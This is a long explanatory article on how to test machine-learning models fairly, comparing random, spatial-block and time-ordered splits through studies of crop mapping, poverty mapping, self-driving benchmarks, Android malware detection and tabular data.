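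The comparison could have detected a large advantage from sharing a border with a training patch, for example if the model had memorised fields that cross the border, but it could easily have missed a small one. If a country had 100 test patches, 20 of them isolated, and IoU varied between patches with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between the groups would have to exceed about 0.075 to be significant. Kerner and colleagues report no sizes or intervals for the differences, so their result is consistent with a modest advantage in every country. Pooling the countries would have given a more sensitive test.

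It also could not detect any advantage that both groups shared. An isolated patch in the middle of a block is only about 1.5 km from the nearest possible training patch, so it usually has the same climate and farming customs, and similar field shapes. Another of the team's experiments shows how much these local similarities can matter. A model trained without any data from Cambodia and Vietnam had an IoU of 0.43 there, and 0.55 after further training on local labels.

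### Where random sampling falls short

Cost is the most common obstacle. Heuvelink, a senior researcher at the soil-data institute ISRIC, acknowledged in a lecture that probability sampling is not always feasible, partly because it is expensive (ISRIC, 2021). Random points can fall on remote hillsides or on land whose owner refuses entry, and if these points are skipped, the sample no longer represents the whole area. Greater precision also raises the cost. Halving the width of the interval in the worked example would take 1,600 points, and an interval of the original width for each of 20 districts would take 8,000.

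Wadoux and colleagues reply that other teams have already used probability samples to check global maps of biomass and land cover. Such checks are easier when experts can label the points from detailed images, as they did for WorldCereal's cropland map. Crop types are harder to label this way, since millet and sorghum can look very similar from above. The proof of unbiasedness also covers only how the points are chosen, so if experts mislabel some of them, the score measures agreement with the experts rather than with what is on the ground.

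Most existing datasets can't substitute for a new sample. De Bruin and colleagues describe them as mixtures of several collections, each with its own formal or opportunistic design, so nobody knows how likely a given place was to be included. Cross-validation may still come close to the true accuracy, but Wadoux and colleagues concede that users can't verify this in practice.

*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports a random and a spatial score together and treats them as bounds on the true performance. The true performance can fall outside such bounds. In the simulated campaign in Goriška, random folds and spatial blocks both gave scores that were far too high.

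A probability sample also measures the accuracy of only one map, which is less than many developers want to know. A developer who wants to use the same model in another country needs a new sample there. Rolf treats map accuracy and model performance as separate things to measure, so both sides of the dispute could be right about different questions. Wadoux and colleagues are sceptical, because they say studies that claim to validate a model rarely define what that means and in practice report the accuracy of a map.

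Nobody can sample future years. *On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) gives the example of predicting where an invasive species will spread. The spread has not happened yet, so nobody can collect samples of it. Similarly, a team can draw a random sample of next year's fields only once the crops are growing, but it has to decide whether to rely on the model before then. Brus sees little use for the mean of an underlying process in most observational research, but makes an exception for time series, where people may care about more than the period they observed.

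## The case for holding out whole regions

Many teams want to know how well a model will work in a district or country before anyone has drawn a probability sample there. To imitate this, they keep every label from some area out of training and use those labels only for testing. People who favour such tests argue that a random split lets a model score well by recognising places from its training data, which doesn't help in a new place.

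### How neighbours give away the answer

Suppose a team has labelled 1,000 pixels in 50 fields, 20 pixels per field, and each field grows one crop. A random 80/20 split puts 800 pixels in the training set and 200 in the test set. The average test pixel then has about 15 training pixels from its own field. The chance that it has none, because the other 19 pixels in its field are also in the test set, is below one in a trillion. If the number of labelled pixels varied between fields, test pixels with no training pixels from their own field would come mostly from fields with only one or two labelled pixels.

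Pixels from one field look alike partly because they share a soil colour, a sowing date and the same hazy days, which have little to do with the crop. A flexible model can learn to match these details to the crop, and its score is inflated when it is tested on other pixels from the same fields. This is called spatial leakage. For example, if the fields are divided evenly among five crops, a model that has learned only to recognise the 50 fields and match each to its crop will get nearly every test pixel right under the random split, but only about 20% right in new fields.

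The remedy is to assign whole fields to either training or testing, with 40 for training and 10 for testing. This makes the test harder and its score noisier. If the model tends to get a whole field right or wrong and its true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.14. Treating 200 pixels as independent would have given 0.03. Cross-validation with five folds of ten fields tests all 50 and reduces the standard error to about 0.06.

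A random split leaks more when the labelled points lie closer together. Agharia and Gupta (2026), in *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise*, trained a wheat classifier for Punjab in India on 679 points and tested it on another 170, split at random. They set no minimum distance between points, warn that some test points may lie close to training points, and recommend spatial blocks for future work. But Punjab covers about 50,000 square kilometres, so the 849 points average only about one per 60 square kilometres. Unless the points bunch together, few test points will share a field with a training point, so the leak is probably much smaller than in the example above.

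### Building a block split

A block split assigns whole areas, such as fields, grid squares, administrative districts or countries, to training or test. *CITYREP* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting things like population and surface temperature in small cells across eight cities. It lays a 10 × 10 grid over each city, holds out 20% of the blocks for testing and uses 10% of the remaining blocks for validation. It repeats this with five different draws, and every model gets the same blocks.

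Block size matters a great deal. The benchmark's developers also tried a 20 × 20 grid, which makes each block half as wide. These are the R-squared values for land surface temperature, averaged over the eight cities:

| Model | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates only | 0.378 | 0.720 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.509 | 0.612 |
| Average of all 11 models | 0.339 | 0.527 |

AlphaEarth is a set of embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained model uses to summarise satellite data for each place. It had the best score on the coarser grid, but on the finer grid a model given only each place's coordinates beat all ten others. Temperature varies smoothly, so a model can fill in a small block from its surroundings. Road density varies more abruptly, and its average rose only from 0.288 to 0.320. A block-split score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the block size and roughly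 how smoothly the quantity varies.

Even a large block has edges, where test examples lie next to training examples. In a square block b kilometres wide, the share of the area within d kilometres of the edge is

1 − (1 − 2d/b)²

About 36% of a 5 km block lies within 500 metres of its edge, compared with 4% of a 50 km block. A team can deal with the edges by leaving a buffer, a strip around each test block where it uses no training labels. For small blocks, this excludes a lot of land from training relative to the area tested. A 1 km buffer around a 5 km block covers about 24 square kilometres, nearly as much as the block itself. A very wide buffer also makes the test harder than the intended use, as the 350 km buffer did in the Amazon simulation.

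Splitting by block can also upset the balance of classes. If all the vineyards are in one valley and that valley goes into the test set, the model never sees a vineyard in training. A team can draw several assignments of blocks to the training and test sets and keep one that gives each set a fair share of every class, as long as it chooses before seeing any model's score. However, a well-balanced test set is less informative about how the model will perform in regions with a different mix of crops.

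### Why ecologists argued for blocks

Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, made the general case. They start from the fact that a model nearly always lacks some variable that matters, and that this missing variable usually has a spatial pattern of its own. We can write the true answer at a place as

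y = g(x) + s + e

where g(x) depends on the model's inputs in the same way everywhere, s is a local effect missing from the inputs, and e is noise.

A model can often pick up the effect of location even when location isn't one of its inputs. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a lizard that spread gradually through a group of islands from a single source. Its present range depends on that history, but climate also varies from island to island. A model with climate as its input will use climate as a stand-in for location, even if climate has no effect on the lizard. Its predictions will be good among the same islands but could fail completely elsewhere. The usual check, looking for spatial patterns in the model's errors, can miss this because the model has already fitted the pattern using climate.

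As a made-up example, suppose g(x) accounts for 14% of the variance in y, s for 39% and e for 47%, and the three are unrelated. A model that has learned both g(x) and s gets an R-squared of 0.14 + 0.39 = 0.53 close to its training points. Far from them, it can't predict s. If it predicts no local effect there, its R-squared is 0.14. If it wrongly carries over a local effect of the same size from somewhere else, the variance of its errors is 0.47 + 0.39 + 0.39 = 1.25 times the variance of y, and its R-squared is −0.25.

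The first two results match a real case. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton and colleagues trained a random forest on forest inventories from central Africa to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data. R-squared was 0.53 with random cross-validation, which means the model explained about half of the variation in biomass, but 0.14 with spatial blocks, which is barely better than predicting the average everywhere. Even the statisticians who defend random samples found that blocks were the most accurate method when they later ran a simulation that copied the locations of these inventories.

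Roberts and colleagues recommend blocks wherever the data have this structure, even for predictions within the same region. That goes too far for some maps, since random cross-validation was nearly unbiased in the Amazon simulation when the training points were spread evenly. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking can require a model to extrapolate. Climate changes with latitude, so holding out the northern third of a country may remove every cold site from training. The test then measures extrapolation to cold conditions, and it will overstate the error for someone who only wants to fill gaps between existing sites.

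Benchmark designers also took up the idea. *WILDS*, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, brought together ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In one, a model estimates the wealth of African villages and towns from satellite images, and is tested in countries for which it had no training labels. In another, a model recognises buildings and land use in images from later years, and is scored mainly on its accuracy in the part of the world where it does worst. For both datasets, the team also trained comparison models on data that included some from the test population, to check whether the test examples were simply harder.

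### Recent estimates of the difference

The drop is often much smaller than in central Africa. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used mobile phone records and satellite data to find the poorest of Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units. Their score is the share of the poorest quarter of units, as ranked by a census index of household assets, that the model also places in its poorest quarter. A random forest scored 0.870 when they split the units at random. It scored 0.829 when they kept all the units in each larger division, about 42 per division, on the same side of the split.

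The drop of 4.1 percentage points means that the model missed 17.1% of the poorest units instead of 13.0%, an increase of nearly a third. Even the lower score may reflect some leakage. Neighbouring divisions can resemble each other, and one phone mast can serve places on both sides of a boundary. The team also can't establish whether the neural network it used to summarise the satellite images had already learned from the labels of the held-out divisions.

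In *CITYREP*, random splits raised scores for most models and tasks and changed some rankings. The increase was largest for densely sampled quantities such as population and surface temperature, and smaller for economic output, which has far fewer cells. Temperature scores rose because a random split puts cells derived from the same measurement into both the training and test sets, as it did with pixels from the same field. The temperature data come from a satellite product with 1 km pixels, but the benchmark divides London into about 295,000 cells, more than a hundred for every original pixel.

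Holding out whole provinces in Sri Lanka gave a much wider range of results. Algama and colleagues left out one province at a time and scored the model on ranking the units within it. The score was 0.944 in Western Province, 0.809 in Southern, 0.578 in Uva and 0.461 in Northern. Random selection would score 0.25. Testing only on Northern Province would have suggested that the model barely works in new places, but its score in Western Province was higher than on the random split.

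### Unfamiliar regions and harder regions

Those provincial scores illustrate the main objection to regional tests, which is that a low score can have more than one cause. The model may do badly in Northern Province because it had no training labels from there. Or the poorest places there may be hard to pick out even with local labels, perhaps because most units in the province are similarly poor. Algama and colleagues mention infrastructure, livelihoods, past conflict and phone coverage as possible explanations, but did not test any of them.

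Mozaffari, Castaño and colleagues (2026) show in *TerraNostra-Bench* how much a score can change when only the choice of held-out regions changes. Their models reconstruct yearly land-use maps of the world at 1 km resolution. They divided the globe into cells of about 1,000 by 500 km at the equator and assigned each cell entirely to training, validation or testing. One model had an accuracy of 0.846 on the benchmark's standard test regions. They then divided the cells into five folds and retrained the model five times, each time holding out a different fold for testing. Accuracy fell to between 0.757 and 0.793, but macro F1 hardly changed, averaging 0.698 over the folds against 0.704 on the standard regions. They conclude that the accuracy figures reflected how common each type of land was in the test area, not the quality of the model.

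Macro F1 doesn't always solve the problem. Another of their models uses the previous year's map as an input, which helps less where land use is changing. Its accuracy ranged from 0.614 to 0.777 over the five folds, and its macro F1 from 0.553 to 0.667. Its accuracy was lowest on the two folds with the most change. The standard test regions happened to be unusually stable, so scores on them overstated this model's performance.

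R-squared has a similar weakness, because it compares the errors with the spread of the true values. Suppose a model predicts temperature with an RMSE of 2 degrees everywhere. Its R-squared is 0.75 in a block where the true values have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, but 0 in a block where the standard deviation is 2 degrees. *CITYREP* also reports RMSE for this reason.

To separate the two explanations, a team can make the comparison that the WorldCereal splits lacked, and score models trained with and without local labels on the same examples. Call the original region A and the new one B. Then

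drop from A to B = (score in A − score in B with local labels) + (score in B with local labels − score in B without them)

The first bracket mostly reflects how hard B is, and the second is the loss in score from having no local labels. The WorldCereal team's French model gives a rough example. Its F1 was 0.18 lower in Latvia than in France, and 3,000 Latvian training samples recovered 0.14 of that. If the Latvian test fields stayed the same, only the remaining 0.04 came from Latvia being harder, and more local labels might have reduced it further.

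The objection is weaker when every block takes a turn as the test set, because random folds and spatial blocks then test the same examples and neither method has the harder ones. This is true of the comparison in central Africa and approximately true of the 4.1 points in Sri Lanka, where Algama and colleagues averaged over 200 random draws. But these comparisons still can't show whether a model has memorised particular places or learned something useful about the district, such as when its farmers sow.

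### A driving benchmark with a control

A study of self-driving models has gone furthest in separating these explanations. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests driving models on recordings of real drives. A model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then scores the plan from 0 to 100, and other road users do not react to it. The score is zero if the planned path leaves the road or hits another vehicle.

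The recordings come from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the same streets appear repeatedly. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Their new split assigns whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing, which reduced the figure to 0.2%. They kept all four cities in each set and spread situations such as roundabouts and hotel drop-off zones across the sets.

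They trained four models on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), while LTF and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP takes only the car's own motion and recent path as input, so it can't recognise a place.

A benchmark would normally score each model on the test set of its own split. By that measure, DiffusionDrive scored 2.1 points lower on the new split, DrivoR 1.4 lower and LTF only 0.3 lower. However, the new test set was probably easier, since Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher on it, and this hid part of the loss from removing the overlap. People usually cite differences in difficulty to argue that a regional drop is exaggerated, but an easier test set can also make the drop look too small.

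Poh and colleagues therefore compared the models on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version of a model had seen in training. Only the versions trained on the original split had often seen the same places on other drives.

| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on new split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
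| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

All the models did worse with the new training set, but those with sensors lost at least twice as much as Ego-MLP. Its loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of how much the change in training data lowers the score of a model that can't recognise places. The two training sets were nearly the same size, but the new one had a different mix of cities.

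The last two columns are stronger evidence. Poh and colleagues divided the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Nearly all of the loss for the models with sensors came from the 6,769 scenes where one had. In the other 1,172 scenes, the models trained on the original split had no advantage. They should have done better there as well if they had become better at driving overall or had learned the general style of each city's roads. The loss was also largest within 2 metres of a training drive and statistically indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 metres, which is hard to explain except by memory of particular places.

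The two groups of scenes are not perfectly matched, since 739 of the 1,172 unvisited scenes are in Singapore. But within Singapore and within Pittsburgh, the difference between visited and unvisited places was clear for all three models with sensors. In Boston it was clear for DiffusionDrive and LTF but not for DrivoR. Las Vegas had only 41 unvisited scenes, too few to conclude much. LTF's odd gain of 2.8 points came from about ten Singapore drives by one vehicle and disappeared when those drives were excluded. The team repeated the training three times for DiffusionDrive and LTF and found a loss in every pairing of runs. They trained DrivoR and Ego-MLP only once on each split.

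Most of DiffusionDrive's average loss of six points came from a rise in the share of scenes where it scored zero, from 5.4% to 10.6%. Its average in the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, the versions of DiffusionDrive and LTF trained on the new split scored zero because they planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left and went off the road. The versions that had trained on drives along that street scored 98.

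### Roads that no camera sees

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, which shows more directly what they memorized. About 65% of the mapped area is out of sight, either outside the camera images or behind something. Poh and colleagues measured the overlap (IoU) between the predicted road and the real one. With the original split, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground. With the new split, it scored 0.54 and 0.48. The version trained on the new split presumably reached 0.48 because some hidden road is easy to guess from the visible part. But both models use sensor data from a single moment, so the version trained on the original split could hardly have drawn hidden roads as accurately as visible ones without having learned them in training.

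The developers had trained DiffusionDrive and LTF to draw these maps, which might have caused the memorising. Poh and colleagues removed the mapping task and repeated the comparison with one training run per split. DiffusionDrive again lost about 5.5 points, and LTF lost 5.8, up from 3.5. DrivoR, which never had a mapping task, also lost 3.4 points.

Researchers building models that draw road maps had found the same problem earlier. Poh and colleagues credit Roddick and Cipolla (2020) with the first geographic split of nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Yuan and colleagues later showed that about 85% of the dataset's standard test data overlaps with the training data, and that map models lose about half their accuracy without the overlap. Lilja and colleagues (2024) reported that one such model fell from 61.5% to 26.7% in average precision, which measures how many map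 elements a model finds and how many of its finds are right.

Poh and colleagues used Lilja's split to test SparseDrive, which draws a map and plans a path. Its map precision fell from 55.1% to 22.3%, and the share of its plans that ended in a collision rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. They did not repeat the same-scene comparison for nuScenes, so some of this decline in performance may come from harder test scenes.

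### A contrary result from Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. They removed all the Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's training data, retrained DrivoR and found no drop in its score, so they concluded that memory of locations was unlikely to explain how well such models drive. They tested on a newer, two-stage version of the benchmark. The first stage uses recorded scenes, and the second uses computer-generated views of those scenes as they would look if the car had left its recorded path.

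In reply, Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and tested only on recorded scenes. DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the newer benchmark's recorded scenes, DiffusionDrive lost 19 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 16.

This doesn't fully settle the disagreement, because Poh and colleagues left DrivoR out of the Pittsburgh experiment and did not run the stage with generated views. DrivoR did lose points in their main comparison, including 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh places that training drives had passed, so it is unlikely to be immune to the effect. The generated views may matter more, because a remembered route could be less useful to a car that starts away from it. If so, both teams would be right about their own test.

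Memory of places is also useful in some applications, such as a taxi service that runs its cars on the same streets every day. The original split may be a fair test for that service. But the overlap between training and test locations misleads people who read the score as a measure of how well the model would drive on new streets.

Someone who plans to use a model in one region may not need to know why its score dropped there. If the test labels represent the region well, they should expect the lower score, whether the region is harder or only unfamiliar. A researcher who attributes the drop to the random split has to show that a loss remains when models trained with and without the region are tested on the same examples. To attribute it to memorised places in particular, the researcher also has to show that the loss shrinks where no training data lay close by, as it did in the driving study.

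## The case for holding out later years

Labels are usually old by the time people use the model trained on them. A crop model trained on fields from 2017 to 2021 may have to map those of 2025, and a virus scanner has to classify apps that did not exist when its developers collected their examples. People who favour time-ordered tests copy this situation by training on earlier data and testing on the latest period. A random split mixes the dates, so the model can learn from examples newer than those in the test set.

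### What mixing the dates hides

Malicious software shows the problem. Criminals release the same program in many slightly different variants, together called a family. If a family has ten variants and a random split puts 80% of apps in the training set, the chance that a test variant has no relative in the training set is about one in two million. A classifier can then score well by recognising relatives, which doesn't help it with a family that appears after training. The random split causes temporal leakage, meaning that information from after the test date reaches the model during training.

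A model can also lose accuracy without a leak, because the world changes. Farmers sow earlier, hospitals adopt new treatments and phone makers update their operating systems. A random split hides this loss too, since its training and test examples come from the same years. A team can remove a leak by putting its data in date order, but change continues after the test, so the team can only measure it and retrain. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) describes change over time in tabular data as mostly concept shift. If that is correct, retraining needs new labels.

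Language models can be tested on questions they saw in training, even when nobody has split a dataset at random. Developers train them on text from the web, and a public benchmark's questions and answers may have been posted there before training ended. Questions written after training ended avoid this problem.

### Rolling the cut-off forward

Forecasters use a procedure called rolling-origin testing:

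1. Sort the examples by date and choose a cut-off. Everything the model learns from must come from before it, including the data for choosing between variants of the model.
2. Leave a gap after the cut-off, as long as new labels take to arrive.
3. Test on the period after the gap. This period should be as long as the model will stay in use before the next retraining.
4. Move the cut-off forward, retrain and test again, and report every score as well as the average.

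With labels from 2017 to 2023 that take a year to arrive, the rounds could look like this:

| Round | Training years | Gap | Test year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2017–2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| 2 | 2017–2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| 3 | 2017–2021 | 2022 | 2023 |

The early rounds have less training data, which can make a model look worse than it would be today. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, therefore starts with the latest cut-off and works backwards, dropping any round that would train on less than half of the data. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) test each model on every period, earlier and later, to see how accuracy changes with distance from the cut-off. They used school portraits, product reviews and summaries of scientific papers. The models with the highest accuracy inside the training period tended to lose accuracy fastest after it.

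A gap between the training and test periods matters when correct labels take time to arrive. A bank doesn't know in January which of December's borrowers will default. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites research showing that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. Someone training a malware classifier at the start of 2015 would have had settled labels only for apps from 2013 and earlier. Pendlebury and colleagues trained on all of 2014 and tested from January 2015, using labels that had settled in the meantime, so even their strict test was slightly easier than real use.

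Inputs need the same care as labels. An AlphaEarth embedding summarises a whole calendar year of satellite data, as Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*. A test that maps 2023 fields from 2023 embeddings is fair for a map that comes out in 2024, but not for one that a ministry needs in July 2023. Choosing which inputs to keep can also leak information from later years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the malware study, avoided this by using only apps from the training year to cut more than two million features down to 10,000.

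### A middle year and the last year

Some teams leave out a year from the middle of their data, as the WorldCereal team did in France. This is usually an easier test than leaving out the last year, and a simple model of drift shows by how much. Let s(t) be something that affects the right answer in year t but isn't among the model's inputs, such as how early the wheat turns green. Suppose it moves by an independent random step u(t) each year, with mean zero and variance v:

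s(t) = s(t − 1) + u(t)

A model with labels from the years on both sides can use their average. Its error is then

s(t) − [s(t − 1) + s(t + 1)] / 2 = [u(t) − u(t + 1)] / 2

which has variance v/2. A model that has labels only from the past can do no better than last year's value, so its error is u(t), with variance v. For a map made h years after the last labels, the variance is hv. A test on a middle year would therefore understate this part of the squared error by a factor of two for next year's map, and by a factor of eight for a map four years ahead.

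A steady trend makes the last year even harder to predict than a middle year. If wheat turns green two days earlier every year, the average of the two neighbouring years gives a middle year's date exactly, while the previous year's date is off by two days and the date from four years earlier is off by eight. But if years differ only because of one-off weather, the neighbouring years are no more useful than any others for predicting the year between them, and a middle year is as hard to predict as the last.

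Testing on years before the training data is also extrapolation, but it can be easier than testing on later ones. Pendlebury and colleagues tested two malware classifiers in both directions. The classifiers had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.49 on older apps, but 0.58 and 0.32 on newer ones. Old malware families keep circulating, so later training data contain many relatives of earlier malware. Teams sometimes have to test on earlier years. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) predicted where a wild gentian grows in Norway and Sweden. They trained on sightings from 2003 to 2018 and tested on sightings from 1994 to 2002, because most sightings were recent and were needed for training. Validation folds that separated both places and periods brought only modest benefits in their data, which varied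 little over time.

### The sample size is the number of years

Suppose a model scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.62 and 0.79 in four held-out years. The average is 0.75. The standard deviation is 0.085, so the standard error of the average is 0.085 / √4 = 0.043. With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.61 to 0.88.

Labelling more fields hardly narrows this interval. If k is the number of years and m the number of independent fields in each, then

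variance of the average = (variance between years) / k + (variance between fields) / (k × m)

With 10,000 fields a year, the second term almost disappears, but the first stays the same. A drought that worsens the model's predictions affects thousands of fields at once, so even if the team visits more fields, it still tests the model on only one drought.

Next year's score is even more uncertain, because it may be another 0.62. The 95% interval for a single new year is 0.75 ± 3.18 × 0.085 × √(1 + 1/4), which runs from about 0.44 to above the maximum score of 1. These formulas assume that yearly scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, but neither assumption is safe here, since rolling rounds share most of their training data and one score is far below the others. Still, four years of testing can't rule out a very bad fifth, and a single held-out year can't show how much scores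 vary between years.

Splitting the held-out years into months gives more scores but little more information. Twenty-four monthly scores from two years still cover only two growing seasons, or two versions of an operating system.

### Early evidence from malware, hospitals and photographs

Published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers had reached 0.99 when Pendlebury and colleagues re-tested two classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin is a linear classifier that looks at features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid is a random forest that looks at how parts of the app's code call each other. They compared ten-fold cross-validation over the whole period with training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016. Kan and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, replacing MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural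 network that uses Drebin's inputs. The scores are F1 for malware, which made up 10% of the apps.

| Classifier | Apps from | Cross-validation | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

These are among the largest drops in any field, but they have more than one cause. Cross-validation trained each classifier on nine-tenths of all the apps, while the time-ordered test trained it on a single year, so part of the drop may come from having less training data. The two tests also used different test apps. And the time-ordered test is harsh as a measure of products that are updated regularly, because the classifier went two to four years without retraining. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows and PDF malware.

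An unrealistic mix of classes can hide the decline. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware to 90% in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 on later years. A classifier that flagged every app as malware would have scored 0.95 on such a test. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require the test set to have a realistic share of malware as well as a later date. They also require harmless and malicious apps to come from the same months. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by spotting functions that Android added later.

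In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) extended the question to other fields. They trained models on the earlier years of five datasets, then compared scores on held-out examples from those years with scores on later years. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the row for deaths in hospital, which gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.

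| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a pupil, from a school portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

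Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which scores fell substantially, so the table shows how large the drop can be but is little evidence of how often it happens. It also illustrates the shortage of test years. The land-use test had only two, 2016 and 2017. The score averaged 54.1% across them and was 46.0% in the worse year, so it must have been about 62% in the other, which is higher than the score within the training years. A team that had held out only that better year would have concluded that its model didn't get worse over time. On the portraits, accuracy was higher in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s, although the training data ended around 1970, so errors don't always grow with time.

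### Business records

Much of the later work concerns tables in which each row is one case, such as a loan or a delivery. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on such tables. They found 53 that could drift because the data accumulated over time, but only 15 had the timestamps that a time-ordered test needs. Another 11 contained leaks.

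The team then assembled eight dated datasets from prediction contests and a large technology company, covering tasks like loan default, restaurant cooking times and courier arrivals. For each, they made three time-ordered and three shuffled splits with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows. Matching these numbers removes the difference in training size that complicates the malware results. Scores were generally worse on the time-ordered splits and varied more between training runs. XGBoost, a decision-tree method, also lost part of its lead over neural networks, and Rubachev and colleagues suspect that it had been exploiting the leak. However, the two kinds of split had different test rows, so the later rows may simply have been harder to predict.

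Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, avoided this problem by using the same later test set throughout. In one experiment they also kept the same validation set and changed only how recent the training data were. More recent training data improved the scores of three methods by 1.62% on average. This small difference is a fairly clean measure of how much older labels lower scores.

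Cai and Ye's main finding complicates the advice to keep all data in time order. In the original benchmark, the newest rows before the cut-off serve as the validation set, so the model never trains on them. Cai and Ye instead drew the validation rows at random from the whole period before the cut-off. Test scores improved by an average of 2.17% over 11 methods, although the standard deviation between runs rose by 154%. When they trained on the newest rows and validated on older ones, scores improved by almost the same amount, 2.18%, and the standard deviation rose by only 17%. These results suggest that recent labels are more useful for training a model than for choosing between its variants. They don't support a random test set, because the test set was later than the training data in every case.

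The newest studies test foundation models for tables, which developers pretrain on many other tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that every such model does worse under distribution shift. The gaps range from 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift, and time is only one kind. In *Beyond IID*, these models remained competitive with older methods on time-ordered data with up to 100,000 training rows.

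### Cropland in Maine, 2018 to 2023

A model can perform almost as well in a year it was not trained on. Mughees and colleagues used AlphaEarth embeddings to separate cultivated from uncultivated land in Maine, in the north-eastern United States. They cut out 192 image patches, each about 2.2 km wide and kilometres apart, and reserved 20 for testing. The labels came from the Cropland Data Layer, a yearly map by the US Department of Agriculture. They trained one random forest for each year from 2018 to 2023 and tested each one on the 20 reserved patches in all six years.

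The model trained on 2023 labels classified 92.5% to 93.8% of pixels correctly, depending on the year. Models tested on the same year as their training labels scored between 93.4% and 94.3%. The 2023 model did worst in 2019, scoring about 0.9 points below the model trained on that year's labels. Labelling every pixel uncultivated would have scored about 82%. Apart from 2023, the 2023 model was tested only on earlier years, but other models were tested on years later than their training labels, and most of those tests also showed a loss of only a fraction of a point.

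Overall accuracy understates the loss because most of the land is uncultivated. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for the two classes, was at least 90.6% when the training and test years matched. Across all combinations of years, it fell as low as about 86%, so it dropped by more than four points for at least one pair of years.

A small loss was likely here because the model had satellite data from the year it was mapping and lacked only the labels. Cultivated land also tends to stay cultivated. If 4% of pixels changed class each year, copying last year's labels would score 96%, better than any of these models. A harder test would score only the pixels that changed. Mughees and colleagues cite an evaluation by Ma and colleagues, which found that the same embeddings had limited sensitivity to time. They suggest that one property may explain both results, since embeddings that barely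 change from year to year transfer well but capture less of what did change.

The result probably does not carry over to maps of individual crops, because farmers rotate them. In the WorldCereal tests, cropland scores held up in the unseen year while crop-type scores fell by more than a tenth. The result also does not carry over to new places. Mughees and colleagues did not test any, but they cite a study of irrigated cropland in China and the United States in which the same embeddings transferred well between years but less well between regions.

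### Questions older than the model

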